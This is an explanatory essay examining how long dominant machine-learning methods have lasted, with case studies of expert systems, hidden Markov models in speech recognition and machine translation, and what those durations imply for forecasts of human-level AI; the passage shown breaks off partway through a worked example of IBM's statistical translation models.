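# How long methods in machine learning last before they are replaced, and what that says about when human-level AI will arrive

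## The claim, and the different durations it can refer to

Machine learning is the part of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program acquires a skill from data instead of following rules that a person wrote. AI research began in the 1950s, and its main method has changed several times since. Researchers first relied on search through possible moves, then on rules that specialists dictated to programmers, then on statistical models, and then on large neural networks. Today's best-known systems, including ChatGPT and Claude, are large language models (LLMs), very large neural networks that learn to predict text.

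Some researchers doubt that LLMs can ever become human-level AI, meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as a capable person. (Many writers call this artificial general intelligence, or AGI.) Some people go on from that doubt to a conclusion about dates:

1. In machine learning, a dominant method has taken ten to thirty years to replace.
2. Today's dominant method, the LLM, will not reach human-level AI.
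3. So human-level AI must wait for a replacement, and is at least that far away.

Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *New Paradigms Won't Save You* describes a looser version of the claim as a popular objection to worries about AI. The objection is that LLMs can never be AGI, that AGI needs a new paradigm, and that AGI is therefore too remote to worry about. He thinks the conclusion doesn't follow even if the premises are true. By contrast, the Effective Altruism Forum post *On January 1 2030 there will be no AGI* argues that AGI needs deep scientific discoveries, that nothing suggests they are close, and that they "could easily take many decades".

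The figure of ten to thirty years circulates as a rule of thumb, with no known originator. One early written use comes from the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda (2022), who remarks in passing in *Post 45* that "it takes 10-30 years to go through a paradigm". He was arguing for urgency, on the grounds that even if the current approach turned out to be a fad, another could plausibly produce human-level AI within his lifetime. People in both camps have used the same figure, because thirty years is a long time to someone who expects AGI before 2030 but not to someone asking about the rest of his life.

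Similar rules of thumb give different durations. In *The Cycle of AI*, Justin Skycak says the cycle repeats "every couple decades", but he dates search to about 1960, expert rules to 1980, statistical learning to 2000, neural networks to 2010 and transformers to 2020, so the gap falls from 20 years to 10 after 2000. Hao (2019), drawing on the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, wrote in *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next* that a different technique dominated each decade.

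Step 1 could refer either to how long methods stay dominant or to how long their replacements take to arrive, while step 3 refers to the time from today until human-level AI. Even if both premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the ten to thirty years start now and measure the time until human-level AI arrives.

### What there is to replace

A neural network is a program made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds them up, and passes a result to the next layer. To train the network, engineers run examples through it, measure how far its output is from the right answer, and use an algorithm to adjust all the weights slightly to reduce the error. Engineers don't set the weights by hand, and they can't easily tell what a given weight represents.

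Deep learning is machine learning with networks of many layers, and it has dominated the field since about 2012. In *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, Vasant Dhar (2024) explains that it appealed to people because they no longer had to turn raw data into "features", as earlier systems required. For example, before a diagnostic program could use a medical scan, someone had to describe the scan in terms such as "inflammation". A deep network takes in the raw image. Layers near the input come to respond to lines and colours, and later layers combine these into larger parts such as windows, doors and street signs.

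The transformer is a 2017 design for deep networks. Its central component, attention, estimates how relevant each item in a sequence is to every other item. Dhar illustrates the need for it with two sentences about a chicken that did not cross the road, one ending "because it was wet" and the other "because it was tired". The word "it" means the road in the first and the chicken in the second, and only the final adjective shows which. Because attention compares every item with every other, the computation grows with the square of the sequence's length. A text of 1,000 items has about a million pairs, and one of 2,000 has about four million.

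An LLM is a large transformer trained to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. Developers then usually train it further using people's ratings of its answers and reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that led to a high score.

Nearly every LLM is a transformer, every transformer is a deep network, and every deep network is a neural network. A person who says that today's method needs replacing may therefore mean anything from a new design within deep learning to a replacement for neural networks.

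### Paradigms

People in this debate usually call a dominant method a "paradigm", a term from Thomas Kuhn's 1962 book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. For Kuhn, a paradigm gives a science puzzles and the tools for solving them. Scientists work within it until troublesome failures, or "anomalies", pile up and they lose confidence in it. A revolution follows if a rival takes over. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains that he used the word broadly, for all the theories, instruments and values that a community shares, and narrowly, for a single achievement that others take as their model.

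Kuhn's scheme fits AI only roughly. He was writing about natural sciences such as physics, chemistry and geology, according to a Routledge guide to his book, and AI is at least half engineering. For machine learning, a simpler definition is enough: a paradigm is a method, with its tools and standard problems, that most leading researchers in a field take for granted.

Kuhn held that a new paradigm has to keep much of the old one's problem-solving power as well as fix its failures. This does carry over to machine learning, where a single impressive result need not displace the established method. He also held that scientists have no rule for weighing one solved puzzle against another. This carries over less well, because machine learning has something close to such a rule in the benchmark, a fixed test on which rival methods receive comparable scores. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience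 to Epistemic Monoculture*, credit benchmarking with setting the stage for the deep learning revolution. Benchmarks also let us estimate the year in which one method overtook another.

### Four dates and four durations

Call the dominant method the incumbent and the method that displaces it the successor. Four dates then describe a method's career:

1. the year someone published its core idea;
2. the year it first clearly beat the incumbent on a standard test;
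3. the year most leading systems used it;
4. the year most leading systems no longer did.

The periods between consecutive dates are the method's gestation, takeover and tenure. A fourth duration, development time, is the time from a successor's first notable result to human-level AI, if the successor leads there at all.

Suppose researchers build programs to identify birds from recordings of their song, and method A is the standard one. Someone publishes the idea for method B in 1978. It does worse than A for decades, until faster computers let it win the field's annual contest in 2002. Most leading programs use B by 2005 and have switched to method C by 2013.

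| Duration | From | To | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gestation | publication of the core idea | first clear win over the incumbent | 24 years |
| Takeover | first clear win | use in most leading systems | 3 years |
| Tenure | use in most leading systems | most no longer use it | 8 years |
| Development time | first notable result | human-level AI | never observed |

"Ten to thirty years" is true of B's gestation but not of its takeover or its tenure. Suppose two forecasters both believe this rule of thumb. One reads the original paper in 1978 and correctly expects B to need ten to thirty years before it wins anything. The other watches the contest in 2002 and expects A to hold on for another ten to thirty years, but A loses its majority within three. He was wrong because he used the length of a gestation to predict a takeover.

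It is easy to make the same mistake with the argument about LLMs, which has a further complication. The time until a successor delivers human-level AI is the years until its first notable result plus its development time. Long gestations in the past are evidence about the wait for that first result only if the successor's core idea is still unpublished or very new. If the idea was published fifteen years ago, much of its gestation may already be over, and nobody can tell, because people recognise a core idea as such only after it has succeeded. Past tenures are even less direct evidence about that wait, since a rival can produce its first notable result while nearly every leading system still uses the incumbent.

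The second part, the development time, has no precedent, because no method has yet reached human-level AI by the demanding definition above. The closest substitutes are intervals such as the five years that Astral Codex Ten counts between the invention of the transformer and ChatGPT, but those end at a successful product. Anyone who uses past replacements to predict a date for human-level AI has to add an assumption about the development time, and that assumption is not stated in the three-step argument.

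The four dates are themselves imprecise. The date of the core idea is the least precise, because almost every method has predecessors, and moving this date back to one of them can add decades to the gestation without changing the takeover or the tenure. The second date requires a standard test, and some periods had none. Dhar notes that expert systems, the rule-based programs of the 1970s and 1980s, were hard to evaluate even when a project reached that stage. The fourth date may lie in the future, in which case only the minimum length of the tenure is known. Statisticians call such a duration right-censored. Recording the tenure so far as if it were complete would make methods look shorter-lived than they are.

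### How wide is a paradigm?

The largest source of disagreement is how broadly to define a method. Two published accounts divide the same history differently and give quite different durations.

Dhar divides the field into four broad paradigms. The first, expert systems, lasted a little over twenty years, from the mid-1960s to the late 1980s. The second was machine learning, in which programs found patterns in data that people had prepared. It lasted nearly twenty-five years if deep learning took over in about 2012. Deep learning, the third, could work from raw images and sound. The fourth, which Dhar calls "general intelligence", consists of pre-trained models such as GPT that can be used for many tasks. He dates their public arrival to 2023, so deep learning lasted about a decade. These three durations all fit the rule of thumb.

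Alexander's list in Astral Codex Ten covers only the developments that led to modern LLMs, in finer steps: neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron (an early network with more than one layer) in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer and the LLM in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and "test-time compute", which lets a model work through intermediate steps before it answers, in 2024. The first gap is between eight and seventeen years, and the next four are forty-three, seven, five and two years. At most one of the five gaps is between ten and thirty years.

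Neither division records only replacements, however. Alexander compares his landmarks to branchings in an evolutionary tree, and a current chatbot still contains every one of them. His gaps measure how often something important was added, not how long a method lasted before another replaced it. Dhar's last shift has the same problem. He says the deep neural network is the model achievement behind both of his most recent paradigms, so by the four dates deep learning did not lose its place in 2023 and still holds it after about fourteen years. His history therefore has only two completed tenures, both longer than twenty years, and two cases are very few to base a rule on.

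Which methods get counted also depends on the label. According to a history column in Communications of the ACM, the approaches that dominated AI from the 1960s to the 1980s owed nothing to statistics, and neural networks, after their revival, were until recently called machine learning more often than AI. A count of methods in "machine learning" would therefore have to leave out expert systems, while a count for "AI" would begin with them or with the game-playing search programs that Dhar sets aside.

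The three-step argument works only if "method" is equally broad in steps 1 and 2, and its supporters do not always use the word that way. Alexander asks how much of a new paradigm AGI would require. By his account, Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, thinks the first AGIs may well be deep learning systems but not LLMs, while Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic, expects a combination of deep learning and something else. The size of the change affects even Alexander's rough forecast, which is nine more years for an advance as large as the transformer and sixteen for one as large as deep learning. The two long-lasting methods in Dhar's history gave way to changes on the scale of deep learning, while LeCun is calling for one on the scale of the transformer.

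## Expert systems and their replacement by statistical learning

Dhar estimates that expert systems lasted twenty-odd years, counting from the first research projects. The figure is about seven years if the count starts when most leading AI systems were expert systems.

### How an expert system works

An expert system combines a list of if-then rules with an inference engine. People write the rules after questioning a specialist. The inference engine is a general program that works out which rules apply and chains them together.

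MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford built in the 1970s to diagnose blood infections and recommend antibiotics, had about 500 rules. One of them, which van Melle reproduces in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, says roughly this:

> If the organism is Gram-negative (it does not hold a certain laboratory stain), is shaped like a rod, and grows without oxygen, then there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is bacteroides.

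The 0.6 is a "certainty factor", on a scale from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). If the doctor is unsure about some of the conditions, MYCIN weakens the conclusion according to the least certain of the three.

MYCIN works backwards from the conclusion it needs to reach. Another rule, in *Details of the Consultation System*, recommends a treatment if the organism is bacteroides. To apply it, MYCIN has to identify the organism, so it retrieves every rule that draws a conclusion about identity, including the one above. That rule requires the organism's shape, so MYCIN looks for rules that could determine the shape and, if they fail, asks the doctor. A consultation takes about fifty questions, and at any of them the doctor can type "WHY" to see the rule MYCIN is trying to apply.

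### The boom

The first expert system was DENDRAL. Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, began it in the mid-1960s with the Nobel Prize-winning scientist Joshua Lederberg. It inferred the structure of a chemical compound from its formula and a mass spectrometer's readings. MYCIN, a medical system, came next. It was followed by EMYCIN, which kept MYCIN's inference engine but left out the medical rules so that people could add rules for another subject.

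XCON, originally called R1, persuaded businesses to invest in expert systems. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) sold computers in many configurations, and its staff had to check every order for missing or incompatible parts. After several attempts to automate the job had failed, John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote a rule-based program for it. DEC's manufacturing organisation was using the program regularly by April 1980, as McDermott (1980) reported in *R1*. The historian Thomas Haigh, in Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, says DEC boasted that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* gives $25 million for XCON alone. Time adds that for several years companies had no other commercially used expert system to judge the technology by, so a great deal of investment rested on one example.

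Governments invested too. In 1982 Japan launched its Fifth Generation project, whose goals included computers that people could address in ordinary language. Feigenbaum warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing unless the US government funded expert systems on a large scale. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, started its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983, and Britain and the European Community set up their own programmes.

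An American industrial consortium formed to meet the same threat backed the most ambitious project, Cyc. Its leader, Doug Lenat, wanted to write down enough everyday knowledge for a program to learn the rest by reading books and newspapers. He estimated that this would take about 2,000 person-years.

### The bust

By the end of 1987 DARPA had abandoned its flagship self-driving vehicle, and it later shifted its computing funding towards fast numerical machines. The Fifth Generation project produced advances in parallel logic programming but not the human-like reasoning it had promised, according to a popular history on the website Brewminate. Cyc moved to a private company in 1994 and has since grown to 30 million rules, but it has not fulfilled Lenat's original vision. Haigh explains that this is partly because a single consistent body of knowledge proved impossible to build.

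The clearest commercial failure was the Lisp machine. Lisp was the standard programming language of AI research, and two MIT spin-offs sold expensive workstations with processors designed to run it quickly. Cutter Information Corp.'s trade newsletter *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990) reports that several expert-system vendors went out of business in 1987 and 1988, when Lisp companies realised how few customers they would have.

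The same newsletter shows that customers were still using expert systems but moving to ordinary personal computers, Unix workstations and mainframes. It estimates that revenue from mainframe expert-system tools doubled in 1989, from $11 million to $22 million, and that American organisations were running several hundred medium-sized or large systems and several thousand smaller ones. The newsletter was written for people in the business, acknowledges "a less than scientific methodology", and had forecast sales of 7,000 mid-priced tools for 1989, when the total was about 4,500. Still, its estimates suggest that the special hardware failed before expert systems did.

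The boom didn't resume, and the slump that followed is now called the "AI winter". The phrase was in use by 1984, when Drew McDermott of Yale (a different McDermott) told a conference that start-ups might fail, funders might leave and researchers might rename their projects to avoid the words "artificial intelligence".

In *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM), Haigh measures the decline by conference attendance. He reports that combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, fell sharply, and reached its low around 1999, about thirteen years later. It fully recovered only in the early 2010s, about twenty-five years after the peak.

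Those figures probably overstate how much research shrank. Buchanan (2005), in *Some Recollections about the Early Days of AAAI*, recalls that the expert-systems boom increased attendance at the American AI society's conferences, which had large trade shows attached. Attendance could therefore fall sharply when the vendors and their customers stopped coming, even if no researcher changed jobs. Haigh himself has seen no evidence that universities dropped their AI courses or that many established AI professors left, although research grants became harder to get.

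The later recovery did not revive expert systems either. The AI Index (2018), an annual collection of statistics, shows that attendance in 2018 was 4.8 times its 2012 level at NeurIPS and 6.8 times at ICML, both machine learning conferences. Conferences on symbolic reasoning, the tradition that includes expert systems, hardly grew.

### Why the method stalled

Feigenbaum maintained that an expert system with a few hundred carefully chosen rules could match a skilled professional. XCON started with 480 configuration rules, and *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway et al., 1987) reports that it had 6,200 by 1987.

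Collecting rules from specialists was slow. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed the specialist, drafted rules and ran them on test cases. When the program made a mistake, the engineer traced it back through the chain of rules and consulted the specialist again. Van Melle says that medical knowledge was difficult to express as decision rules, and that backward chaining often confused specialists who were new to it. EMYCIN saved developers from writing a new inference engine, but each new subject still needed its own rules, which took more time from the scarce specialists whose work the system was meant to reduce.

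The finished systems were also brittle, meaning they could fail badly on cases just outside their rules. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) explains that systems which reasoned from first principles took steps too small for large practical problems, so only researchers used them. Practical systems mostly used "canned problem-solving tactics". A doctor who meets an unfamiliar case can fall back on general knowledge of the body, but MYCIN had 500 rules about infections and could not recognise heatstroke. Cyc was an attempt to supply the missing background knowledge, but people still had to write it down by hand, which was slow.

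Maintenance was the main burden on companies. Soloway and colleagues report that about half of XCON's 6,200 rules changed every year, or some sixty a week, and that changing them was getting harder even though the program still performed satisfactorily. Van Melle lists as an advantage of rules that a programmer can add, delete or change one without drastically affecting the rest, which may well have been true at 500 rules but was not at 6,200. DEC designed a new programming language and began rewriting all of XCON in it. By 1989 the company had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems.

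Few firms could afford to keep an expert system correct. Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both began as disputed ideas that start-ups with university connections turned into products. Databases became standard business equipment, while most buyers of expert-system software struggled to develop the skills to use it. So the collapse had causes beyond hype. Even a better-run industry would have found expert systems too expensive to keep correct.

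### No successor was waiting

Expert systems lost their standing before a rival had beaten them, whereas the later methods in this history were usually replaced after a rival beat them on some test. *Whither AI*, a retrospective on 1993 to 1995, describes the major challenge of that time as finding a path for the field.

Bayesian networks were one candidate to replace expert systems. Judea Pearl of the University of California developed them in the 1980s and described them in a 1988 book. A Bayesian network links possible causes to their effects and uses the laws of probability to update its estimates as observations arrive. This addressed a weakness of systems like MYCIN, whose certainty factors were only loosely based on probability. But Bayesian networks still needed specialists, because Pearl expected people to define the relationships in the network.

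Other researchers wanted programs to learn from examples. Decision trees learn a sequence of questions that sorts cases into classes, and support vector machines learn a boundary that separates two classes by the widest possible margin. Neural networks regained attention in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams publicised a practical way to train networks with several layers. By 1996 commercial machines were using such networks to read cheques, but the networks stayed marginal in AI research until the 2010s. Meanwhile some laboratories turned to genetic algorithms, which improve candidate solutions by recombining the best of them, or to simple robots modelled on insects.

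The outcome also differed between subfields. Statistical methods had displaced hand-written rules in language processing by about 1992, but no approach had become similarly dominant in AI as a whole. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, which soon became the standard, gave probability special attention but covered many approaches, and devoted one of its 27 chapters to neural networks.

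The length of the gap between the fall of expert systems and the rise of their successor depends on how broadly one defines the successor. If all of statistical learning counts as one method, it was in place within about five years. If Bayesian networks, support vector machines and neural networks count separately, no single method led the whole field until deep learning did in about 2012, roughly 22 years after the fall. People who expect a long wait after LLMs can fairly point to the second reading. On that reading, we could have convincing proof that LLMs had failed and still know little about when something better would arrive.

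A gap isn't inevitable, though. AI researchers had changed direction once before, in the late 1960s and 1970s, from general-purpose reasoning programs towards stored knowledge. *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that the field grew steadily in those years, although many histories describe a first AI winter then. Lecture slides by Haigh show that one professional AI group grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978.

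### Dating the rise and fall

The last of the four dates is hard to determine because companies kept using rules after researchers lost interest in them. Haigh notes that during the 1990s software firms sold the same basic idea under the name "business logic", and rule-based automation became central to network security. The table therefore gives the date of the method's fall in AI research and in products that vendors sold as AI.

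| Event | Best estimate | Reasonable range | Reason for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core idea | 1965 | 1965–1975 | DENDRAL began in the mid-1960s, but the term "expert system" became common only about 1975 |
| First clear win | 1980 | 1980–1981 | McDermott reports regular use of XCON in 1980; Time says it went on line in 1981 |
| Use in most leading systems | 1983 | 1982–1985 | The Fifth Generation project began in 1982; IBM, a latecomer, entered in 1984 |
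| Most leading systems no longer use it | 1990 | 1987–1995 | Lisp vendors were failing by 1987; the new standard textbook appeared in 1995 |

*The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* gives the date for the term. The second date is a judgement because the field had no standard test. XCON beat DEC's manual checking and the failed attempts to automate it.

On the best estimates, gestation took 15 years, takeover 3 and tenure 7. Other dates within the ranges give 5 to 16 years for gestation, 1 to 5 for takeover and 2 to 13 for tenure. The rule of thumb fits the gestation, but it fits the tenure only with dates near the far ends of the ranges. Dhar's figure covers roughly the whole period from the first date to the last, which is 25 years here. Rules in business software have no agreed fourth date.

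## Speech recognition: about thirty years of hidden Markov models

Speech recognition supports the ten-to-thirty-year rule much better than expert systems do. The hidden Markov model (HMM), a statistical method, replaced hand-written rules in the 1980s and stayed in most leading systems for about thirty years. Its end is hard to date because neural networks replaced one component of it years before they replaced the rest.

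### How the method works

Gales and Young (2007), in *The Application of Hidden Markov Models in Speech Recognition*, describe a basic recogniser, which prepares and models speech as follows:

1. A program takes a short slice of the recording every hundredth of a second and reduces it to about 40 numbers. These describe how strong the different frequencies are and how they are changing.
2. A dictionary spells each word in phones, the basic sounds of a language. English has about 40 phones, and "bat" contains three.
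3. The model represents each phone as a chain of states, usually three, which correspond roughly to its beginning, middle and end. "Bat" is then a chain of nine states. With each new slice the model either stays in its current state or moves to the next, and each option has a fixed probability. If the probability of staying is 0.8, the state lasts five slices on average, but it can last longer when someone speaks slowly.
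4. Each state has a Gaussian mixture, which is a weighted sum of bell curves. The mixture scores how likely a given set of 40 numbers is in that state. A single bell curve would be too simple, because people pronounce the same vowel in different ways.

The states are "hidden" because the recording contains only the sounds. The program scores a path through the states by multiplying together the path's transition probabilities and the mixture's score for each slice. Adding the scores of all the paths for a word sequence W gives P(A | W), the probability of the audio A if the speaker said W.

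The recogniser needs the reverse, the most probable words given the audio. By Bayes' rule, that is the W with the largest value of

P(A | W) × P(W)

The second factor, the probability that someone would say W at all, comes from a separate language model. This model usually estimates each word's probability from the one or two words before it, by counting word sequences in a large body of text. Suppose the audio fits "pat" twice as well as "bat", but "bat" is fifty times as likely after "swung the". The product of the two factors is then 25 times higher for "bat".

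A vocabulary of 5,000 words allows about 10<sup>37</sup> ten-word sentences, far too many to score one by one. But in a hidden Markov model, the next step depends only on the current state, so when several paths reach the same state at the same time, the program can keep the most probable one and discard the rest. It also drops any path that is much less probable than the best one.

Engineers supply recordings with transcripts, and an algorithm learns the probabilities from them. It estimates which slices of the recordings belong to which states, recalculates the probabilities from that estimate, and repeats both steps.

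### From two laboratories to the whole field

James Baker, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, and a group at IBM under Frederick Jelinek developed the method independently. Speech Technology Magazine's *Milestones in Speech Technology Past and Future!* dates Baker's work to 1972. The Computer History Museum's *Audrey, Alexa, Hal, and More* dates Dragon, the recogniser he built with Janet Baker, to 1974. His published overview of Dragon appeared in February 1975, according to the references in *First-Hand*, a page on the engineering history site ETHW. In *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (2009), Jelinek recalls that IBM's first papers followed in 1975 and 1976. He says IBM took up speech recognition because it promised to use a lot of computing power, and the company feared that customers would one day have all they needed.

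Most of their rivals approached speech much as the builders of expert systems approached medicine. In 1971 a study group recommended that recognisers draw on many kinds of knowledge, from acoustics to meaning, and the Pentagon's research agency funded several teams to try this. Jelinek thinks Dragon was clearly the best of the resulting systems. He ranks Harpy, also from Carnegie Mellon, as the best of those that used stored templates and hand-written rules. *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* (Huang, Baker and Reddy, 2014) classes Harpy as a hidden Markov system too. All of these judges had a stake in the method, since Jelinek and Baker invented it and Reddy led the Carnegie Mellon group. Still, if Harpy was a hidden Markov system, the method was ahead by about 1976 whichever of the two systems was better.

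Other laboratories took about a decade to adopt hidden Markov models. Linguists objected that no natural language fits such a simple process, and AI researchers doubted that it could represent higher-level knowledge. Computers were also too slow. By 1984 IBM's Tangora system could recognize a 5,000-word vocabulary in roughly real time, but it needed special processors, training on the speaker's voice, and a pause after every word. In 1987 Carnegie Mellon's Sphinx could recognize speakers it had not been trained on. In 1991 Juang and Rabiner wrote in *Hidden Markov Models for Speech Recognition* that the method had "become predominant in the last several years", judging by papers and conference talks.

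By the mid-1990s recognisers could take dictation from any speaker with reasonable accuracy, and researchers moved on to news broadcasts and telephone conversations. Gales and Young wrote that the basic framework had not changed significantly in a decade or more, although progress had been steady.

Engineers also found ways around the method's faults. The vowels in "mood" and "cool" share a dictionary symbol but sound different, because the neighbouring consonants affect them. IBM therefore modelled each phone separately for every pair of neighbours. With 50 phones that would take 125,000 models, so the group used a decision tree to merge similar ones. Large systems had between 1,000 and 10,000 distinct states after merging.

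### Why the first neural hybrids failed to displace it

Around 1990 Hervé Bourlard, Nelson Morgan and others built hybrid systems that replaced the Gaussian mixtures with a neural network and kept the rest of the HMM. A similar design became standard twenty years later.

*Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) explains why early neural networks did not replace the mixtures. The networks had only one hidden layer between input and output, because researchers lacked the hardware and algorithms to train deeper ones on large amounts of speech. At best they did slightly better than the mixtures, which had been refined for years and were easier to train on many computers at once. Most laboratories therefore kept the mixtures and used neural networks only to supply extra inputs.

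Later results on Switchboard, a standard collection of recorded telephone conversations, show how much the extra layers mattered. Word error rate counts wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words spoken. It was 27.4% for well-tuned mixtures, 25.7% for a network with one hidden layer that took in eleven neighbouring slices at a time, and 19.6% for a network with seven hidden layers and the same number of weights. So the hybrid design was sound in 1990, but researchers had no practical way to build the deeper networks that made it work well.

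### The change of 2009 to 2012

The first sign of change came in 2009, when Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton reported in *Deep Belief Networks for phone recognition* that their system got 23.0% of phones wrong on TIMIT, a small collection of read sentences. The best earlier result was 24.4%. Their system fed the network's output into a standard HMM search.

This was a narrow win on a test with only 24 speakers. At about the same time, another group made a similar gain with Gaussian mixtures, reaching 21.7% by applying the best techniques from commercial-scale systems. The networks regained the lead when Dahl, Ranzato and colleagues (2010) reported 20.5% in *Phone Recognition with the Mean-Covariance Restricted Boltzmann Machine*. Hinton and colleagues warn that improvements on TIMIT don't always carry over to larger vocabularies and noisier recordings.

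Dahl, Yu and colleagues (2011) tested that on spoken queries from Microsoft's Bing search app, which included background noise and music. Earlier hybrids had trained the network to identify one set of states per phone. This one trained it to identify the finer states that depend on neighbouring sounds, which engineers had developed for the mixtures. It got 69.6% of sentences fully right, against 63.8% for a strong mixture system.

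The clearest result came from applying the same method to Switchboard. Seide, Li and Yu (2011), in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, cut the word error rate by about a third, from 27.4% to 18.5%. A mixture system needed nearly seven times as much recorded speech and several passes over each recording to match that.

Hinton and colleagues' paper was itself a sign of how fast opinion moved. It was a joint statement by groups at the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM, and it collected results on five large tasks:

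| Task | Hours of speech used to train the network | Error with mixtures | Error with a deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard | 309 | 27.4% | 18.5% |
| Google Voice Input | 5,870 | 16.0% | 12.3% |
| Bing voice search (share of sentences wrong) | 24 | 36.2% | 30.4% |
| YouTube | 1,400 | 52.3% | 47.6% |
| English broadcast news | 50 | 18.8% | 17.5% |

The network made fewer errors than the mixtures in every comparison, but its largest improvement was on Switchboard. It made only about 7% fewer errors on broadcast news and 9% fewer on YouTube. On Google Voice Input it made 23% fewer, even though the mixtures were trained on far more data.

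Researchers were unsure at first why the networks did so well. The 2009 system relied on "pretraining", in which each layer is first trained to find patterns in audio without labels for the sounds. By 2012 Hinton and colleagues thought most of the gain came from processing neighbouring slices together and from predicting the finer states. On Switchboard, pretraining lowered the error rate by less than one percentage point.

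Companies had to make the networks faster before using them in products. One early system needed 1.6 seconds to process each second of speech. Storing the weights less precisely and using faster processor instructions cut that to 0.21 seconds with no loss of accuracy. Google's comparison already used recordings from its live service. By 2014, Huang and colleagues described Gaussian mixtures as the typical choice "before 2010". Most leading systems therefore probably switched between 2012 and 2014.

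### A replacement in two stages

In these systems the deep network replaced only the Gaussian mixtures. It took a few slices of audio as input and gave a probability for each HMM state. The HMM needs the reverse, the probability of the audio given the state, so engineers divided the network's output by how common each state was in the training data. The transition probabilities, dictionary, language model and search worked as before. The network's training labels also came from the old method, since a mixture-based recogniser first had to mark which state each slice belonged to.

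The change took only a few years, partly because laboratories could replace one component and, as Huang and colleagues point out, keep decades of existing technology.

The Markov model itself was replaced later by "end-to-end" systems, which use a single network trained to turn audio directly into text. They need no hand-made pronunciation dictionary and no chain of states for each phone. Early versions appeared around 2014, when most leading systems were still hybrids. The majority probably switched in the later 2010s, although that date is much less certain than the first.

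The tenure of hidden Markov models (HMMs) runs from the 1980s, when they became predominant, to about 2018. An end date of about 2013 would be wrong because the start and end should refer to the same method, and 2013 is when the tenure of Gaussian mixtures ended. Mixtures also came into use later than HMMs. Some early HMMs had none, and IBM's first recognisers instead sorted each slice of sound into one of 200 types.

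The earlier date matters more for predicting when performance will jump. Seide (2013), in *Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, called the switch to deep networks "arguably the largest gain obtained through a single technology" in the field. He was not neutral, having helped to make the switch, but the error rates show that the gain was large. A forecaster in 2008 who predicted that HMMs would last another ten years would have been about right, but would have been wrong to conclude that no large improvement would come before then.

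### The four dates

| Event | Best estimate | Reasonable range | Reason for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core idea | 1975 | 1972–1976 | Baker was at work by 1972; the main early papers appeared in 1975 and 1976 |
| First clear win | 1976 | 1975–1987 | The early date rests on the inventors' own judgement; Sphinx came in 1987 |
| Use in most leading systems | 1987 | 1984–1990 | Juang and Rabiner wrote "the last several years" in 1991 |
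| Most leading systems no longer use it | 2018 | 2015–2022 | Hybrids were still standard in 2014; the later limit is a rough judgement |

The best estimates are 1 year for gestation (range 0 to 15), 11 years for takeover (0 to 15) and 31 years for tenure (25 to 38). If the tenure ended when neural networks replaced the Gaussian mixtures, it lasted 26 years (22 to 30).

The deep hybrid that replaced the mixtures had the opposite pattern, developing slowly and spreading quickly. If its core idea dates from about 1990, its first clear win from 2011 and its use in most leading systems from 2013, it took about 21 years to get its first clear win and 2 more to reach most leading systems.

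## Machine translation: three changes of method in one field

Translation software has used four methods in turn: hand-written rules, statistics, neural networks built only to translate, and LLMs. The task stayed the same throughout, so translation is a direct test of whether methods are being replaced sooner. By the best estimates, the first three lasted 53, 10 and 8 years, and LLMs have not yet been replaced. The 8-year figure depends on counting LLMs as a new method rather than a larger version of the previous one.

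### Rules

On 7 January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM gave the first public demonstration of machine translation. A computer translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English using a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules. One rule swapped neighbouring words, so that the Russian for "general major" came out as "major general". The organisers had picked sentences that the program could handle. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, said that machines might be translating in important subjects within three to five years.

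In 1966 ALPAC, a committee advising the US government, concluded that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and cost about twice as much. American funding mostly stopped for a decade. Rule-based translation remained in use because there was no other method. Peter Toma, who had worked on machine translation at Georgetown, founded SYSTRAN in 1968, and the US Air Force began using its Russian–English system in 1970. The European Commission bought a version in 1976, and in 1997 SYSTRAN's software powered Babel Fish, a popular free translator on the web.

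A rule-based translation program looks words up in a dictionary, works out the grammar of the sentence, and applies rules to choose and reorder the English words. People had to write the rules and long lists of exceptions for each pair of languages. This work was similar to building an expert system, but SYSTRAN outlived the expert-systems industry by many years.

### Statistics

The statistical method came from the IBM group whose work on speech appears in the previous section. *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation* (Brown and colleagues, 1990) proposed learning from texts that people had translated, starting with the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in French and English. The group's 1993 paper, *The Mathematics of Statistical Machine Translation*, set out five models of increasing complexity.

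Suppose the computer has only two sentence pairs, "la maison" with "the house" and "la fleur" with "the flower". Nobody has marked which word matches which.

1. The simplest IBM model starts by treating every match as equally likely. In the first pair, "la" therefore gives half a count to "the" and half to "house".
2. Over both pairs, "the" collects one full count for "la" and half a count each for "maison" and "fleur". The estimated probability that "the" corresponds to "la" is now 50%, against 25% for each of the others.
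3. The program shares out the counts again using these estimates. "Maison" now splits two to one in favour of "house", and the probability that "the" corresponds to "la" rises to 60%.

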